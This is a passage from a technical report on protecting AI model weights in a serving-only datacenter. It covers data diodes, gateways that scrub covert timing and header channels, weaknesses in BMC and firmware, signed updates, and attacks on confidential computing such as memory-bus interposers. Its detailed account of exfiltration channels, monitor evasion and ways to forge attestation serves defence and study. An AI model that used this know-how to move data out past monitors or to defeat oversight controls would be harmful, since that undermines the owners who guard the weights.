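Together, the two diodes carry data both ways, just as an ordinary cable does, so they don't by themselves keep the weights inside. But they let the owner guard each direction separately. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the request parser can't get a reply over the same link and has to send everything out through the answer path, where the owner can check the format and cap total output. RAND's 2026 design for a secure inference datacenter also relies on diodes.

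### Guards between classified networks

Armed forces and intelligence agencies already use systems called cross-domain solutions to connect networks that must not mix freely. These systems usually let data pass from a less secret network (the low side) to a more secret one (the high side). Data going the other way has to pass a guard, a trusted program that checks each message against a set of rules.

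Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues object in *vCDS* that most such systems are available only to US defense agencies and that outsiders can't examine them. They built their own on the formally verified seL4 kernel. The low and high sides are separate Linux systems on one computer, and the kernel controls all communication between them. The designers list every permitted channel before they compile the software, and no program can create another while the system runs. A diode here is a region of shared memory that one side can only write to and the other can only read. In their example, the high side inspects network traffic for attacks, and the guard checks that data has not changed in transit and filters packets by properties such as their source address.

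This is a useful precedent for a datacenter, with the model on the high side and the customers on the low side. The prototype moved about 151 megabytes per second from low to high, including processing on the high side, which was 29.7% less than an ordinary Linux program. If the path for answers were equally fast, it could carry 12.5 million tokens per second in the 12-byte format. That is enough for more than 6,000 GPUs at 2,000 tokens per second each, so speed is not the main obstacle.

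The proofs leave more important gaps. Besides leaving out timing, they don't show that the list of channels is correct, and Daughety and colleagues knew of no method to verify it. The proofs also don't cover the processor features that encrypt the high side's memory. Unlike an optical diode, this diode depends on the kernel and processor working correctly.

Filtering is also harder for a guard on a model server than for one on a military network. A military guard can look for classified markings or block whole types of document. A guard on a model's answers can check that each token number is valid, but it can't check whether a series of tokens contains a hidden copy of some weights.

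### Hidden messages in timing and headers

A monitor that only counts bytes or reads the contents of answers will miss information encoded in how the answers are sent. Network packets begin with headers, which contain addresses and other delivery details, and some header fields can hold almost any value. For example, a computer that opens a connection picks the port number for its own end. Cankaya and colleagues point out that a choice between ports 5000 and 5001 conveys one bit. At 1,000 connections per second, that is about 10 megabytes a day, and a free choice among the usual ports conveys almost 15 bits per connection.

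Timing can carry messages too. If a monitor divides time into windows of 10 milliseconds, a 100-gigabit link can carry up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in each window, so the number of packets alone can encode about 19 bits. This comes to about 20 megabytes a day. At that rate, sending a terabyte of weights would take over 130 years.

The order of packets from different connections can carry far more. Eight packets can leave in 40,320 different orders, enough to encode 15 bits. If all 625,000 packets in a window belonged to different connections, their order could in theory encode about 11 million bits, or 1.1 gigabits per second. At that rate, a thief could copy a terabyte in about two hours without adding traffic or changing any answers. This is an upper limit, since the thief would have to control every connection and record the exact packet order outside the datacenter.

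Cankaya and colleagues propose a secure gateway to erase these signals. They designed it for international AI agreements, under which an outside inspector would check that a datacenter's operator runs only declared work. The operator might try to smuggle results out, so the problem resembles protecting weights from a dishonest insider.

The gateway sits where traffic has already been decrypted, between the encrypted outside connection and the datacenter's internal network. It treats outgoing traffic as follows:

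- It replaces port numbers, initial sequence numbers and session identifiers with random values, and sets unused padding to zero.
- It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
- It gives each connection a fixed number of packets per window and sends the connections in a set order.
- It calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the contents and sends it to the inspector, who can later demand the original data and have the calculation repeated.

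If either party chose the random values alone, it could hide a message in them. The operator and the inspector therefore each commit to a number before either reveals theirs, and the gateway combines the two. The values are random because predictable sequence numbers would help outsiders hijack connections, though fixed values would be simpler.

Passive fiber splitters are pieces of glass that divide a beam of light without power or software. They give the operator and the inspector separate copies of the signals each needs to check, so neither has to trust the other's processors. The operator can confirm that the inspector receives only hashes, and the inspector can confirm that the gateway used the agreed random values. A company that guards its own weights could also use splitters to let a separate security team check the gateway without being able to alter its traffic.

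A fixed-format gateway needs less of this machinery because it can build every outgoing packet itself with constant headers, which leaves nothing to scrub. It would still need to send packets on a strict schedule. If it serves 100,000 conversations with 50 time slots per second each, and a compromised engine can leave any slot empty, the pattern of gaps can carry up to 5 megabits per second. To prevent this, the gateway could buffer a few tokens at the start of each answer, release tokens at a constant rate, and end the answer with an error if the buffer runs out.

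Even without timing signals, the operator could still send data by faking failures. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 real hardware failures a day. At that rate, choosing the exact token at which each answer breaks off would convey only about a kilobit per day. The answers themselves can carry far more than all these leftover channels, so removing timing signals helps little unless the owner also limits or checks the tokens.

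Nobody has built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller sum for parts. The operator would also have to store its traffic for later checks, and they estimate that hard drives for a year of data from 100,000 GPUs would cost at most about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a datacenter. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, far less than a 100-gigabit link carries, but other researchers have built devices that scrub headers at 100 gigabits per second. The combined design still needs hardware tests and attempts by security specialists to break it.

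The gateway also has to be the only way out. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys routes around it, such as radio, power cables, cooling water and vibrations in metal. In one experiment it cites, researchers sent 17 megabits per second through 6 centimeters of steel. The survey estimates that metal enclosures, filters, jammers and sensors could limit such channels to a few kilobits per second for less than 1% of the price of the hardware they protect. At 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion eight-bit weights would take over three years to leak. The survey's estimate comes from a three-week study and assumes an operator who will stop cheating if the risk of detection is high, but a thief who needs to succeed only once may accept that risk.

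## Device management and the other computers in a server

A gateway is not the only way out of a datacenter if any server has another network connection. Most servers have one for the baseboard management controller (BMC), which operators use to control the server remotely. An attacker who changes the firmware of the BMC or another device may get access to the weights without tampering with the serving program.

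*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, ranks attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI datacenters. Firmware runs with high privileges below the operating system, and reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk does not remove malicious firmware.

### The processors in one server

NVIDIA's DGX B200 has eight GPUs with a total of 1,440 gigabytes of memory, enough for a trillion eight-bit weights. NVIDIA's hardware overview gives the number of each main part, and the *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists most of the firmware. An older list, NVIDIA's *Version 25.02.5*, also includes the network cards. The last column of the table below is based on how such parts normally work.

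| Device | Job | Who can update it | Path to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host processors (2) | Run Linux and the serving program | Host administrator | Direct: they load the weights |
| Boot firmware, on the host processors | Starts the server | BMC user or host administrator | Direct: it runs first and controls what loads next |
| GPUs (8) | Run the model | BMC user or host administrator | Direct: they hold the weights |
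| NVSwitches (2) | Connect the GPUs | BMC user or host administrator | Carry traffic between GPU memories |
| ConnectX-7 network cards (8) | Connect GPUs to other servers | Host administrator | Can read GPU memory if the host allows it |
| BlueField-3 cards (2) | Connect to storage and management networks | Host administrator or the card's own BMC | Host memory, unless other hardware confines them |
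| Intel network controllers (2) | Optional management connections | BMC user or host administrator | Host memory, unless confined |
| Drives (10) | Store the operating system and cached data | BMC user or host administrator | Any weights saved on them, and host memory unless confined |
| PCIe switches (2) and retimers | Route and refresh signals between chips | BMC user or host administrator | The weights pass through them during loading |
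| BMC | Controls the server remotely | BMC user or host administrator | Through the host, and on some models directly |
| GPU tray controller | Manages the GPU tray | BMC user or host administrator | Through the firmware of the GPU tray |
| Firmware-checking chips (at least 3) | Check the firmware of other parts | BMC user or host administrator | None, but they vouch for parts that have one |
| Security chip (TPM) | Stores keys and startup records | BMC user or host administrator | May hold a key to the weights |
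| Power supplies (6) | Convert mains power | BMC user or host administrator | None, but they can send messages to the BMC |
| Programmable logic chips | Switch power and signals in the right order | BMC user or host administrator | Depends on the wiring |

This comes to at least 48 devices with firmware, not counting the retimers and programmable logic. Intel's chipset contains another processor, the management engine, whose firmware normally comes with the boot firmware. NVIDIA (2025) documents a separate BMC on the BlueField card, so the server may contain four management computers: the main BMC, one on each of the two BlueField cards, and the GPU tray controller.

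NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* describes two ways to install most of this firmware. Someone with the BMC's address, user name and password can send it over the network, or an administrator can install it from the host's operating system. An intruder who steals either login can therefore try to replace the firmware of nearly every part, with only the signature checks to prevent it.

If a serving-only version of this server loaded its software and weights over the ConnectX cards, it wouldn't need the ten drives, the BlueField cards or the Intel network controllers. That would remove 14 of the 48 devices, but most of the devices closest to the weights would remain.

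### What a BMC does

With a BMC, an operator can set up a new server from another city:

1. When someone plugs the server in, a standby supply starts the BMC, which loads its own operating system, often Linux, from its own flash memory. The main processors are still off.
2. The operator logs in through the BMC's network port, using a web page or an interface for automated tools.
3. The operator picks a disk image, and the BMC presents it to the server as a USB drive.
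4. The BMC turns on the main power, and the server boots from that image.
5. The BMC sends the operator a picture of the screen and passes on keystrokes, so the operator can install the operating system.
6. The operator uses the BMC to update the firmware of other parts.
7. While the server runs, the BMC reads temperatures, voltages and fan speeds, and reports faults.

Cisco's setup guide for one of its GPU servers explains how to install Ubuntu using the BMC's remote console and remote media. An intruder with the BMC login can follow the same steps with a different disk image.

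The operating system can't do much about a compromised baseboard management controller (BMC). Moore (2026) points out in *Lights Out* that the BMC starts before any host software and runs until someone cuts the mains power. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't touch the BMC's flash memory. Even a firmware upgrade may not help. iLOBleed, malware discovered in 2021 on Hewlett Packard Enterprise controllers, faked the upgrade and stayed in place.

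Some BMCs can also access the host's memory while the server runs. Moore cites work from 2019 in which researchers did this on HPE and Dell controllers. The HPE controller had a 16-megabyte window onto the host's memory, and the operating system couldn't detect its use. Newer chips may allow less access. According to *Lights Out*, a companion talk, one link on the AST2600, a common BMC chip, can write but not read. Write access alone would still be dangerous, because an intruder could use it to change the serving program.

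Attestation helps against a false disk image, but it helps little if the BMC changes the host's memory after the check. If the processor encrypted the host's memory, most of what the BMC reads there would be useless.

Attackers who break into the host can also move into the BMC. Moore found that on servers with OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware, a host administrator can create BMC accounts without knowing a BMC password. An attacker can thus stay in the BMC after the owner reinstalls the host.

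An attacker could also use parts such as network cards and power supplies, which share an internal bus with the BMC. The BMC queries each part for a description. According to Moore, it doesn't authenticate the replies, and the code that reads them can overrun its memory. A malicious power supply has no access to the weights, but it might be able to take over the BMC, which may have access to them. So the owner can't ignore a device just because it has no direct path to the weights.

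### The MegaRAC flaw and the findings of 2026

AMI writes MegaRAC, BMC firmware that more than a dozen server makers build into their products. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* describes a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, that let anyone who could reach such a BMC skip the login. MegaRAC can accept requests from its own host without a password, and it identified those requests by a line of text that any sender could write. An attacker could create an administrator account and then use all of the BMC's functions. One of the affected machines was the HPE Cray XD670, an eight-GPU server for AI.

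AMI had fixed a similar flaw in 2023, and Eclypsium couldn't tell whether the new one came from an incomplete fix or another change. Eclypsium knew of no attacks when it published. On June 25, 2025, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists July 16 as the deadline for action.

The DGX B200 may use AMI's firmware too, though that wouldn't mean it had this flaw. TechSpot names NVIDIA among AMI's customers, and Ubuntu's hardware listing for the server includes virtual devices from American Megatrends (AMI).

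AI has made this kind of research much faster. Moore examined 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors with language models, using 38 billion tokens in one month, and produced 123 confirmed findings. He also scanned the internet and found 83,659 BMCs that anyone could contact. Of the 40,634 hosts that responded over IPMI, an old management protocol, 59% sent a scrambled password before any login, which lets an attacker try to guess the original offline. The protocol requires this, so no update can fix it without breaking the standard.

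TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that the new flaws affected HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo and Huawei, among others. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a post for the security company runZero, disclosed critical flaws in the open-source firmware OpenBMC that let attackers bypass the login and gain higher privileges. Switching from AMI's firmware to OpenBMC therefore would not have made a server safe.

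Supermicro has disclosed two flaws that someone could exploit after logging in to a BMC. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure* on a flaw found by the AI cloud company CoreWeave describes how a BMC administrator could run arbitrary commands on the controller and perhaps compromise it permanently. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure* on findings by the firmware security company Binarly describes a signature check that could accept a specially crafted firmware image. Boot firmware has similar problems. *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) reported a buffer overflow in it in October.

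Guo and Tomlinson write that AI datacenters still lack established security standards and best practices. Their draft describes the threat from BMCs but proposes mostly general solutions, such as hardware that checks firmware and strict authentication of every request. It doesn't specify which BMC functions an owner should remove.

### A separate management network

The cheapest defense is to connect the BMCs to a network of their own. The DGX B200's BMC has a separate port for this, according to NVIDIA's *Core Components*, part of a reference design. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating this network as Tier 0, the most sensitive class, because an attacker who takes it over can spread across the whole cluster. Nanos and colleagues tested GPU cloud providers in 2026 and found that some had left BMC networks open to customers.

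Connecting BMCs with separate cables doesn't guarantee that their network stays separate from the hosts' network. Many BMCs can share the host's network port, and Moore notes that one command can switch a BMC to that port. An intruder on a host can also get into its BMC and from there into other BMCs. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* warns that the 2026 flaws may let attackers get around network separation.

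The owner can reduce these risks by fixing the management network's routes so that each BMC can reach only one management computer and never another BMC. A small gateway in front of that computer could accept only a few commands, such as "restart server 412". These restrictions would block many unnecessary services. NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*, a guide for the newer DGX B300, lists a dozen network ports to keep open, including several for discovering devices automatically, which a fixed datacenter doesn't need.

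For 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, this network needs one cable per server and 27 switches with 48 ports each. The switches have their own operating systems, but the operators keep nearly all their remote repair tools, so the running cost is low.

### A smaller controller

Oxide Computer Company, which sells complete racks of servers, replaced the BMC with a microcontroller far too small to run Linux. The microcontroller controls power and temperature and provides a text console, but no remote screen or virtual USB drive. Its operating system, Hubris, is written in Rust. Engineers set the list of tasks when they compile Hubris, and it has no operation that creates a new task while it runs. This is close to what a serving-only machine requires.

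Oxide's controller can still write to the flash chip the host boots from, so it remains part of the trusted computing base. A second small chip checks the controller's firmware. In 2021, an Oxide engineer discovered that even this simple chip contained an undocumented circuit that could change the behavior of its supposedly permanent program memory.

Oxide designed its controller for servers with ordinary processors. An eight-GPU server would also need a replacement for the GPU tray controller, or at least strict limits on it, and that would take NVIDIA's cooperation. Replacing the main BMC may have become easier, since the DGX B300's is on a removable module. Another company could in principle build a simpler module for the same slot.

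Most of the cost would be engineering. Operators could still restart a server and read its temperatures, but they would have to install software another way, for instance from a fixed startup program.

### Chips that check firmware

The DGX B200 already has chips that NVIDIA calls external roots of trust, for the BMC, the boot firmware and the GPU tray. Such a chip typically keeps the main device switched off while it checks the signature on the device's firmware, and lets the device start only if the signature is valid. The chip can also sign a statement about the firmware for attestation.

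Two open designs would let outsiders inspect the checking hardware. OpenTitan, which Google started with several partners, is a design for a complete, separate chip. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a block that manufacturers build into a processor or GPU. Building it in also removes the exposed wires that connect a separate chip to the processor or GPU, which someone with physical access could tamper with.

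A checking chip can keep an intruder from installing permanent malware, but it doesn't fix flaws in the vendor's own firmware. The version of MegaRAC with the login flaw was genuine AMI firmware, so it would have passed the check. The chip therefore complements a smaller controller or a separate network but can't replace either.

Keeping these chips updated takes little server time. Updating one on the DGX B200 takes 34 seconds, although the new version takes effect only after someone cuts all power to the server. A full set of updates takes about 80 minutes per server. If the owner installs a full set every four months, each server loses less than 0.1% of its time.

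### Sensors that only report outward

An owner can keep the sensors but remove remote control by sending the readings through a data diode. The operators can still see when a server is overheating, but they have to send someone to restart it.

An intruder could also steal the weights through a link that only sends data out. Suppose each of 1,250 servers sends 200 four-byte readings per second. The total is one megabyte per second, or 86 gigabytes a day, so an intruder who controlled all the readings could send out a 500-gigabyte model in six days. If each server instead sent 200 one-byte readings per minute, the same theft would take almost four years. Operators rarely need more detail than this, and the readings can stay within the guarded building.

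### Running without remote management

The strictest option is no remote management at all. How practical this is depends mostly on how often servers fail and how soon somebody gets to them. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware failures in large AI datacenters occur daily, sometimes hourly. Meta's training records give a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, an eight-GPU server fails every 260 days on average, a site with 10,000 GPUs has about five failures a day, and one with 100,000 has 48. Servers that only answer requests may fail at a different rate.

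Operators normally leave most of this work to software. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, but only three required significant manual work. NVIDIA sells similar automation, with ready-made procedures for testing and recovering hardware. A site without remote management would have to give up most of this automation.

The table shows the average share of capacity lost while failed machines wait for a visit, assuming that every failure needs a technician and that repairs take no time.

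| Technicians come | Each server works alone | Groups of eight servers share a model |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Every week | 1.3% | 10% |
| Every month | 5.5% | 35% |

Daily visits are therefore essential for large models, but they don't require many people. If each failure takes an hour to fix, a site with 10,000 GPUs needs about five hours of work a day. The greater concern is that more people touch the machines that hold the weights. A simple timer in each server, with no network connection, could avoid many visits by switching the power off and on when the serving engine stops responding.

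Some faults don't need immediate repair. The DGX B200 can run on three of its six power supplies, although with only three or four working it limits each GPU to 800 watts instead of 1,000.

Replacing every failed server with a new one would be far too expensive. At 1.4 failures per server per year, the owner would discard a fleet's worth of servers in less than nine months. Technicians could instead swap each failed server for a spare and repair the failed one in a workshop that never handles weights. The server's service manual has a section on customer-replaceable components (NVIDIA, 2025), so the owner can do part of this work without sending the machine away. Before returning a server, the workshop would have to erase or destroy any part that may have stored weights and reinstall all firmware.

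Some defective chips keep running but give wrong results, which Guo and Tomlinson call silent data corruption. Operators usually search for these chips with special test programs, which a serving-only machine can't run. It can instead process a fixed set of prompts every night, with random token selection switched off, and compare its answers with the expected ones. This won't find every defect, so suspect servers would still go to the workshop for the full tests.

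### Power, cooling and monitoring

A DGX B200 can turn more than 14 kilowatts of electricity into heat, so its owner also depends on the computers that control the building's power and cooling. Guo and Tomlinson leave those controls to a separate NIST effort because their draft covers only the computing equipment.

The boundary between server management and building management is disappearing, especially in racks with liquid cooling. NVIDIA's firmware guide for the GB200, a system that fills a whole rack, lists separate firmware for the power supply shelves and the controllers that manage them. NVIDIA (2025) also covers leak detection for these racks. NVIDIA's cluster management software connects to the building management system and can respond to leaks automatically, according to a June 2025 manual (NVIDIA, 2025).

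An attacker who takes over a cooling controller can shut down the service and may be able to use the controller's link to the cluster software to reach the management network, but they can't read the weights from the controller. Remotely controlled power strips have the same weakness, and Moore's scan found 875 power distribution units on the public internet.

In a serving-only datacenter, these links could be plain electrical signals instead of network connections. A leak detector needs only one wire to a switch that cuts the rack's power. The cooling plant can measure the temperature of the water as it leaves the racks, so it needs no data from the servers. It would react more slowly than a system that receives temperature readings from every chip, so the owner would probably have to run it somewhat colder, which would use more electricity.

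Monitoring software needs similar limits because it collects data from across the datacenter. At one provider, Nanos and colleagues found that the access key behind their own dashboard could read the logs and measurements of every customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency. The data didn't include weights, but it covered GPU use, inference statistics and firewalls, all of which would help an attacker plan a theft.

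The DGX B200 comes with two monitoring and management programs that run on the host, the machine that holds the weights. A serving-only build could replace them with a few counters in the serving engine, such as requests, errors and tokens per minute. Operators would then find unfamiliar faults harder to diagnose and would send more servers to the workshop.

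## Loading weights and updates, and attacks with physical access

A server with no remote management still has to load its programs and weights from somewhere, and whoever controls that source controls what the server runs.

### Signed updates

Most devices check a digital signature before they install an update. The owner signs the update with a private key, and each machine uses the matching public key to check that the signature is valid and that nobody has changed the update since. The machine doesn't check what the new program does, so it can run anything its signers approve, including a program that copies the weights out. It stays limited to serving a model only as long as the signers approve nothing else, so the restriction depends on who signs and how they decide what to approve.

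An attacker may be able to get malicious code signed without stealing the key or finding a dishonest signer. In 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence broke into the build system of SolarWinds, which makes network management software, and changed the code while the system was compiling it. The company's source files looked normal, SolarWinds signed the result, and up to 18,000 customers installed a backdoor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a defense called a reproducible build, which always produces exactly the same file from the same source code. Each signer can build the program on a separate computer and sign only if the results match.

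Old updates are also dangerous because their signatures stay valid after someone finds a flaw in them. An attacker can reinstall the old version and exploit the flaw. Machines can prevent this with a counter that only goes up, but someone with access to the hardware may be able to defeat the counter. *Hello Again* (2026) describes a small circuit board that sits between a processor and its flash chip and gets around this kind of protection on Intel and AMD computers. On AMD computers, the attack works even if the flash chip itself has no flaws. The demonstration used a laptop mainboard.

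Signature methods can weaken over time. Standards bodies have long advised against RSA signatures with 1,024-bit keys, because a well-funded attacker could factor such a key and then sign any program. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that 1,024-bit RSA has since become even weaker. Newer software generally uses longer keys, but a public key in a device's permanent memory stays there for the life of the device. Each server contains dozens of devices, so the owner should find out which signature method each one uses and reject any that still rely on 1,024-bit RSA.

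### Never, by hand or remotely

An owner can update the machines remotely, send technicians to do it, or never update them. The times below assume that ten technicians share the work at a site with 1,250 servers, and that each server takes one technician ten minutes.

| Method | What an attacker needs to install a program | Time to install a fix | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, with programs in read-only memory | Access to the chips | Months, for new hardware | Flaws are permanent |
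| By visit, with a switch that allows writing | A signed program and access to each server | About three working days | People regularly touch the machines |
| Remotely, with several approvals | Enough signers, or control of what they sign | Minutes to hours | One success reaches every server |

AMD's server processors contain a small separate processor that signs attestation statements. Its first startup code is in memory that nobody can rewrite, so a flaw in that code can't be fixed on existing chips. AMD disclosed such a flaw in the Milan generation in 2021, and Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used it to load their own firmware. They didn't need physical access to the server because they could rewrite its flash memory through the baseboard management controller.

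AMD had prepared for attacks on old firmware. The chip holds a secret root seed and, in simplified terms, hashes it 255 − v times before giving it to firmware version v. Nobody can reverse a hash, so old firmware can't calculate the keys of newer firmware. But Shen and Qin found that the chip protected the seed's storage against reading but not writing, which let them recover the seed in two ways. With the seed, an attacker can forge attestation statements for any firmware version. AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack begins with a vulnerability it had already disclosed. Owners can't repair Milan processors, though they can stop trusting them.

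Updating servers in person lets operators fix flaws without allowing anyone to install software over the network. The server's flash chip accepts new data only while someone holds down a physical switch, and the server still checks the update's signature. An attacker therefore needs both a signed program and someone to carry it in. But in-person updates also give people physical access to the servers, and ten minutes alone with one is nearly long enough for some of the hardware attacks described below.

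Remote updates are much faster, so their safety depends on the approvals. Suppose there are five signers, any three of whom can approve an update, and an attacker has an independent chance p of winning over each one. The chance of winning over at least three is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Suppose an update needs signatures from three of five people, and an attacker has the same independent chance of bribing each one. If that chance is 10%, the attacker has less than a 1% chance of getting three signatures. If it is 70%, the attacker's chance is 84%, which is worse than relying on one signer, because the attacker has five people to try. RAND's experts put a crime syndicate's chance of bribing an insider at an ordinary technology company at 60–80%, so the number of signers matters less than how hard each one is to corrupt. Requiring all five signatures would lower the 84% to 17%, but then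 one signer on vacation could hold up an urgent fix. The calculation ignores the chance that a signer reports the bribe, and it assumes the signers are independent, which they aren't really if they all rely on the same build server.

The owner can make machines wait a day after the signers approve an update before installing it, which gives anyone who notices a problem time to object. The owner can also publish every approved version, as Apple does for one of its AI services.

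### The cost of frozen software

AI has made it riskier to leave software unpatched, as Moore's findings in BMC firmware showed. A frozen copy of public software is particularly exposed because every public fix reveals a weakness in the old version. Attackers can compare the old and fixed versions, or have a model do it, and write an attack for machines that will never get the fix.

But updates also introduce new flaws, as vLLM's second entrance did. An owner who freezes a small program can search it for flaws with the same AI tools before installing it, and can ask for a formal proof. This is realistic for a gateway or a loader of a few thousand lines, but not yet for a GPU driver, a Linux kernel or most of a server's firmware.

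It therefore seems best to freeze the small parts and keep a way to update the large ones. RAND recommends that owners of SL5 systems employ experts to look for unknown flaws in every component that protects the weights, and finding such flaws is of little use if nobody can install a fix. If installing the fix takes three days of visits, the owner can switch off the affected machines in the meantime, which protects the weights but loses some service.

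### Encrypted weights and key release

Loading the weights is a separate problem from updating the programs. The usual solution is confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory and prevents the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from accessing it. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both protect a whole virtual machine this way.

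Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how such a program gets the weights, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* gives a similar procedure:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary storage. The decryption key stays on a key server.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a hash of each program it loads.
3. The protected program creates a new pair of keys. It asks the hardware for a signed statement that contains the hashes and the new public key.
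4. The key server checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. In NVIDIA's version, it also checks a report from the GPU, and may pass this to an NVIDIA service.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the program's public key and sends it back.
6. The program decrypts the key, then the weights, and loads them into the accelerators.

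NVIDIA's recent GPUs extend the protected area beyond the processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that in confidential mode the hardware encrypts the links between processor and GPU and between GPUs. A serving-only site would have to check the GPU reports itself or allow a connection to NVIDIA's service, which would add another path through its boundary.

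The key server could be the cloud provider's key service, or it could run on a machine that belongs to the model's owner or inside the TEE. The cloud service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without touching the serving machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require the key to stay inside the TEE, which is harder to build.

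They also suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs a key. This suits a serving-only site, which rarely loads weights. A site with 10,000 GPUs would have only about five failures a day, so a person could approve every key release.

Attestation proves what software a machine has loaded, but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation statement to the network connection that carries it. None prevented an attack in which a client checks a genuine server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The flaw affected Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp, among others. An AI company that sends a decryption key over such a connection could send it to the wrong machine.

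### A trusted loader

The serving program is large and changes often, so every version would need approval if the program could read the weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design in which only a small program, the loader, can decrypt the weights. The loader runs in its own virtual machine, passes the weights to the accelerators, runs calculations on request and returns encrypted results.

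The serving program uses the loader as if it were an accelerator, so Anthropic calls it a "virtual accelerator". The loader accepts programs for the real accelerators only if Anthropic's build server has signed them, and the build server signs only code that several engineers have reviewed. The loader doesn't depend on the model's architecture, so it may not need to change when the model does. Engineers can rewrite the scheduler, the batching or the cache management as often as they like, and their changes can't expose the weights.

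This removes most of the serving software from the trusted computing base, including the web server and the Python code in which researchers found so many flaws. The owner still has to trust these parts:

- the loader and the operating system in its virtual machine;
- the hypervisor, the program that keeps virtual machines apart;
- the accelerators, with their firmware and drivers;
- the build server and the engineers who review code;
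- the security chip and the key server.

The protection also depends on what each signed program can do. A program that returns the results of a single layer could expose the weights, as with Li's hard-wired chip. Reviewers would have to reject such programs even though they look harmless and are useful for debugging.

Anthropic called the design an early sketch. The company couldn't yet rely on encrypted memory shared between the processor and the accelerators, so it depended on its cloud providers for physical security and for the hypervisor. It also mentioned possible additions, such as a limit on outgoing data at the loader.

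Pattern Labs and Anthropic list risks in the underlying technology and risks that the owner's engineers can introduce. Many of the risks from engineers are ordinary mistakes, such as leaving the TEE in debug mode, which lets the host read it, or writing a parser with a bug. An engineer might also forget to remove a retired version from the key server's list, which would let an attacker start that version, exploit a known flaw and get the key. Thieves can also copy the encrypted file and wait until someone breaks the encryption or steals the key, though this matters less as the model ages.

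The underlying technology has had serious flaws as well. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that needs no special hardware. While the machine starts, the attacker changes its internal routing so that AMD's security processor writes to a device the attacker controls instead of memory. The startup checks pass, but the table that protects memory stays empty. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge attestation statements. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that recovers leftover data from an AMD processor's cache. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported both in November.

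Both attacks require control of highly privileged software on the host. In a rented cloud, the provider has that control. In a serving-only datacenter, no other customer shares the machine, and the owner can restrict it to a hypervisor and startup code chosen in advance. An intruder would have to break that restriction before attempting either attack, so confidential computing and a fixed set of programs protect the weights better together than either does alone.

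### Equipment on the memory bus

The attacks that have most damaged confidence in attestation use an interposer, a circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. They work because Intel and AMD encrypt server memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted value as long as the key doesn't change. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the values but can recognize one that appears twice.

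Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, an attack they first disclosed in October 2025, showed how much this gives away. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts, which they assembled with tweezers and a soldering iron. They used it against the Intel program that certifies attestation keys:

1. They took control of the operating system and moved the program's data to the one memory channel they could watch.
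2. To make a signature, the program picks a secret number k and fills a table with values for its calculation. The interposer recorded the encrypted form of each entry.
3. The program then looked up one entry for every few bits of k. By matching the encrypted values, the researchers learned which entry it used, and so learned those bits.

Anyone who learns k, the secret number used to make a signature, can find the private key from that one signature. In the standard scheme, a signature on a message with hash h consists of two public numbers, r and s, and the private key is (s × k − h) / r, modulo a known number. With this key, the researchers could sign a false statement that a program of their choice was running safely inside a TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a statement from another computer, while running GPU work with no protection.

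An engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs, estimates in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that the attack takes about 15 minutes. Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope for its protections. AMD said the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announced that it planned no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a microcode update can't change the encryption. Intel's older design for consumer processors encrypted the same data differently on every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026).

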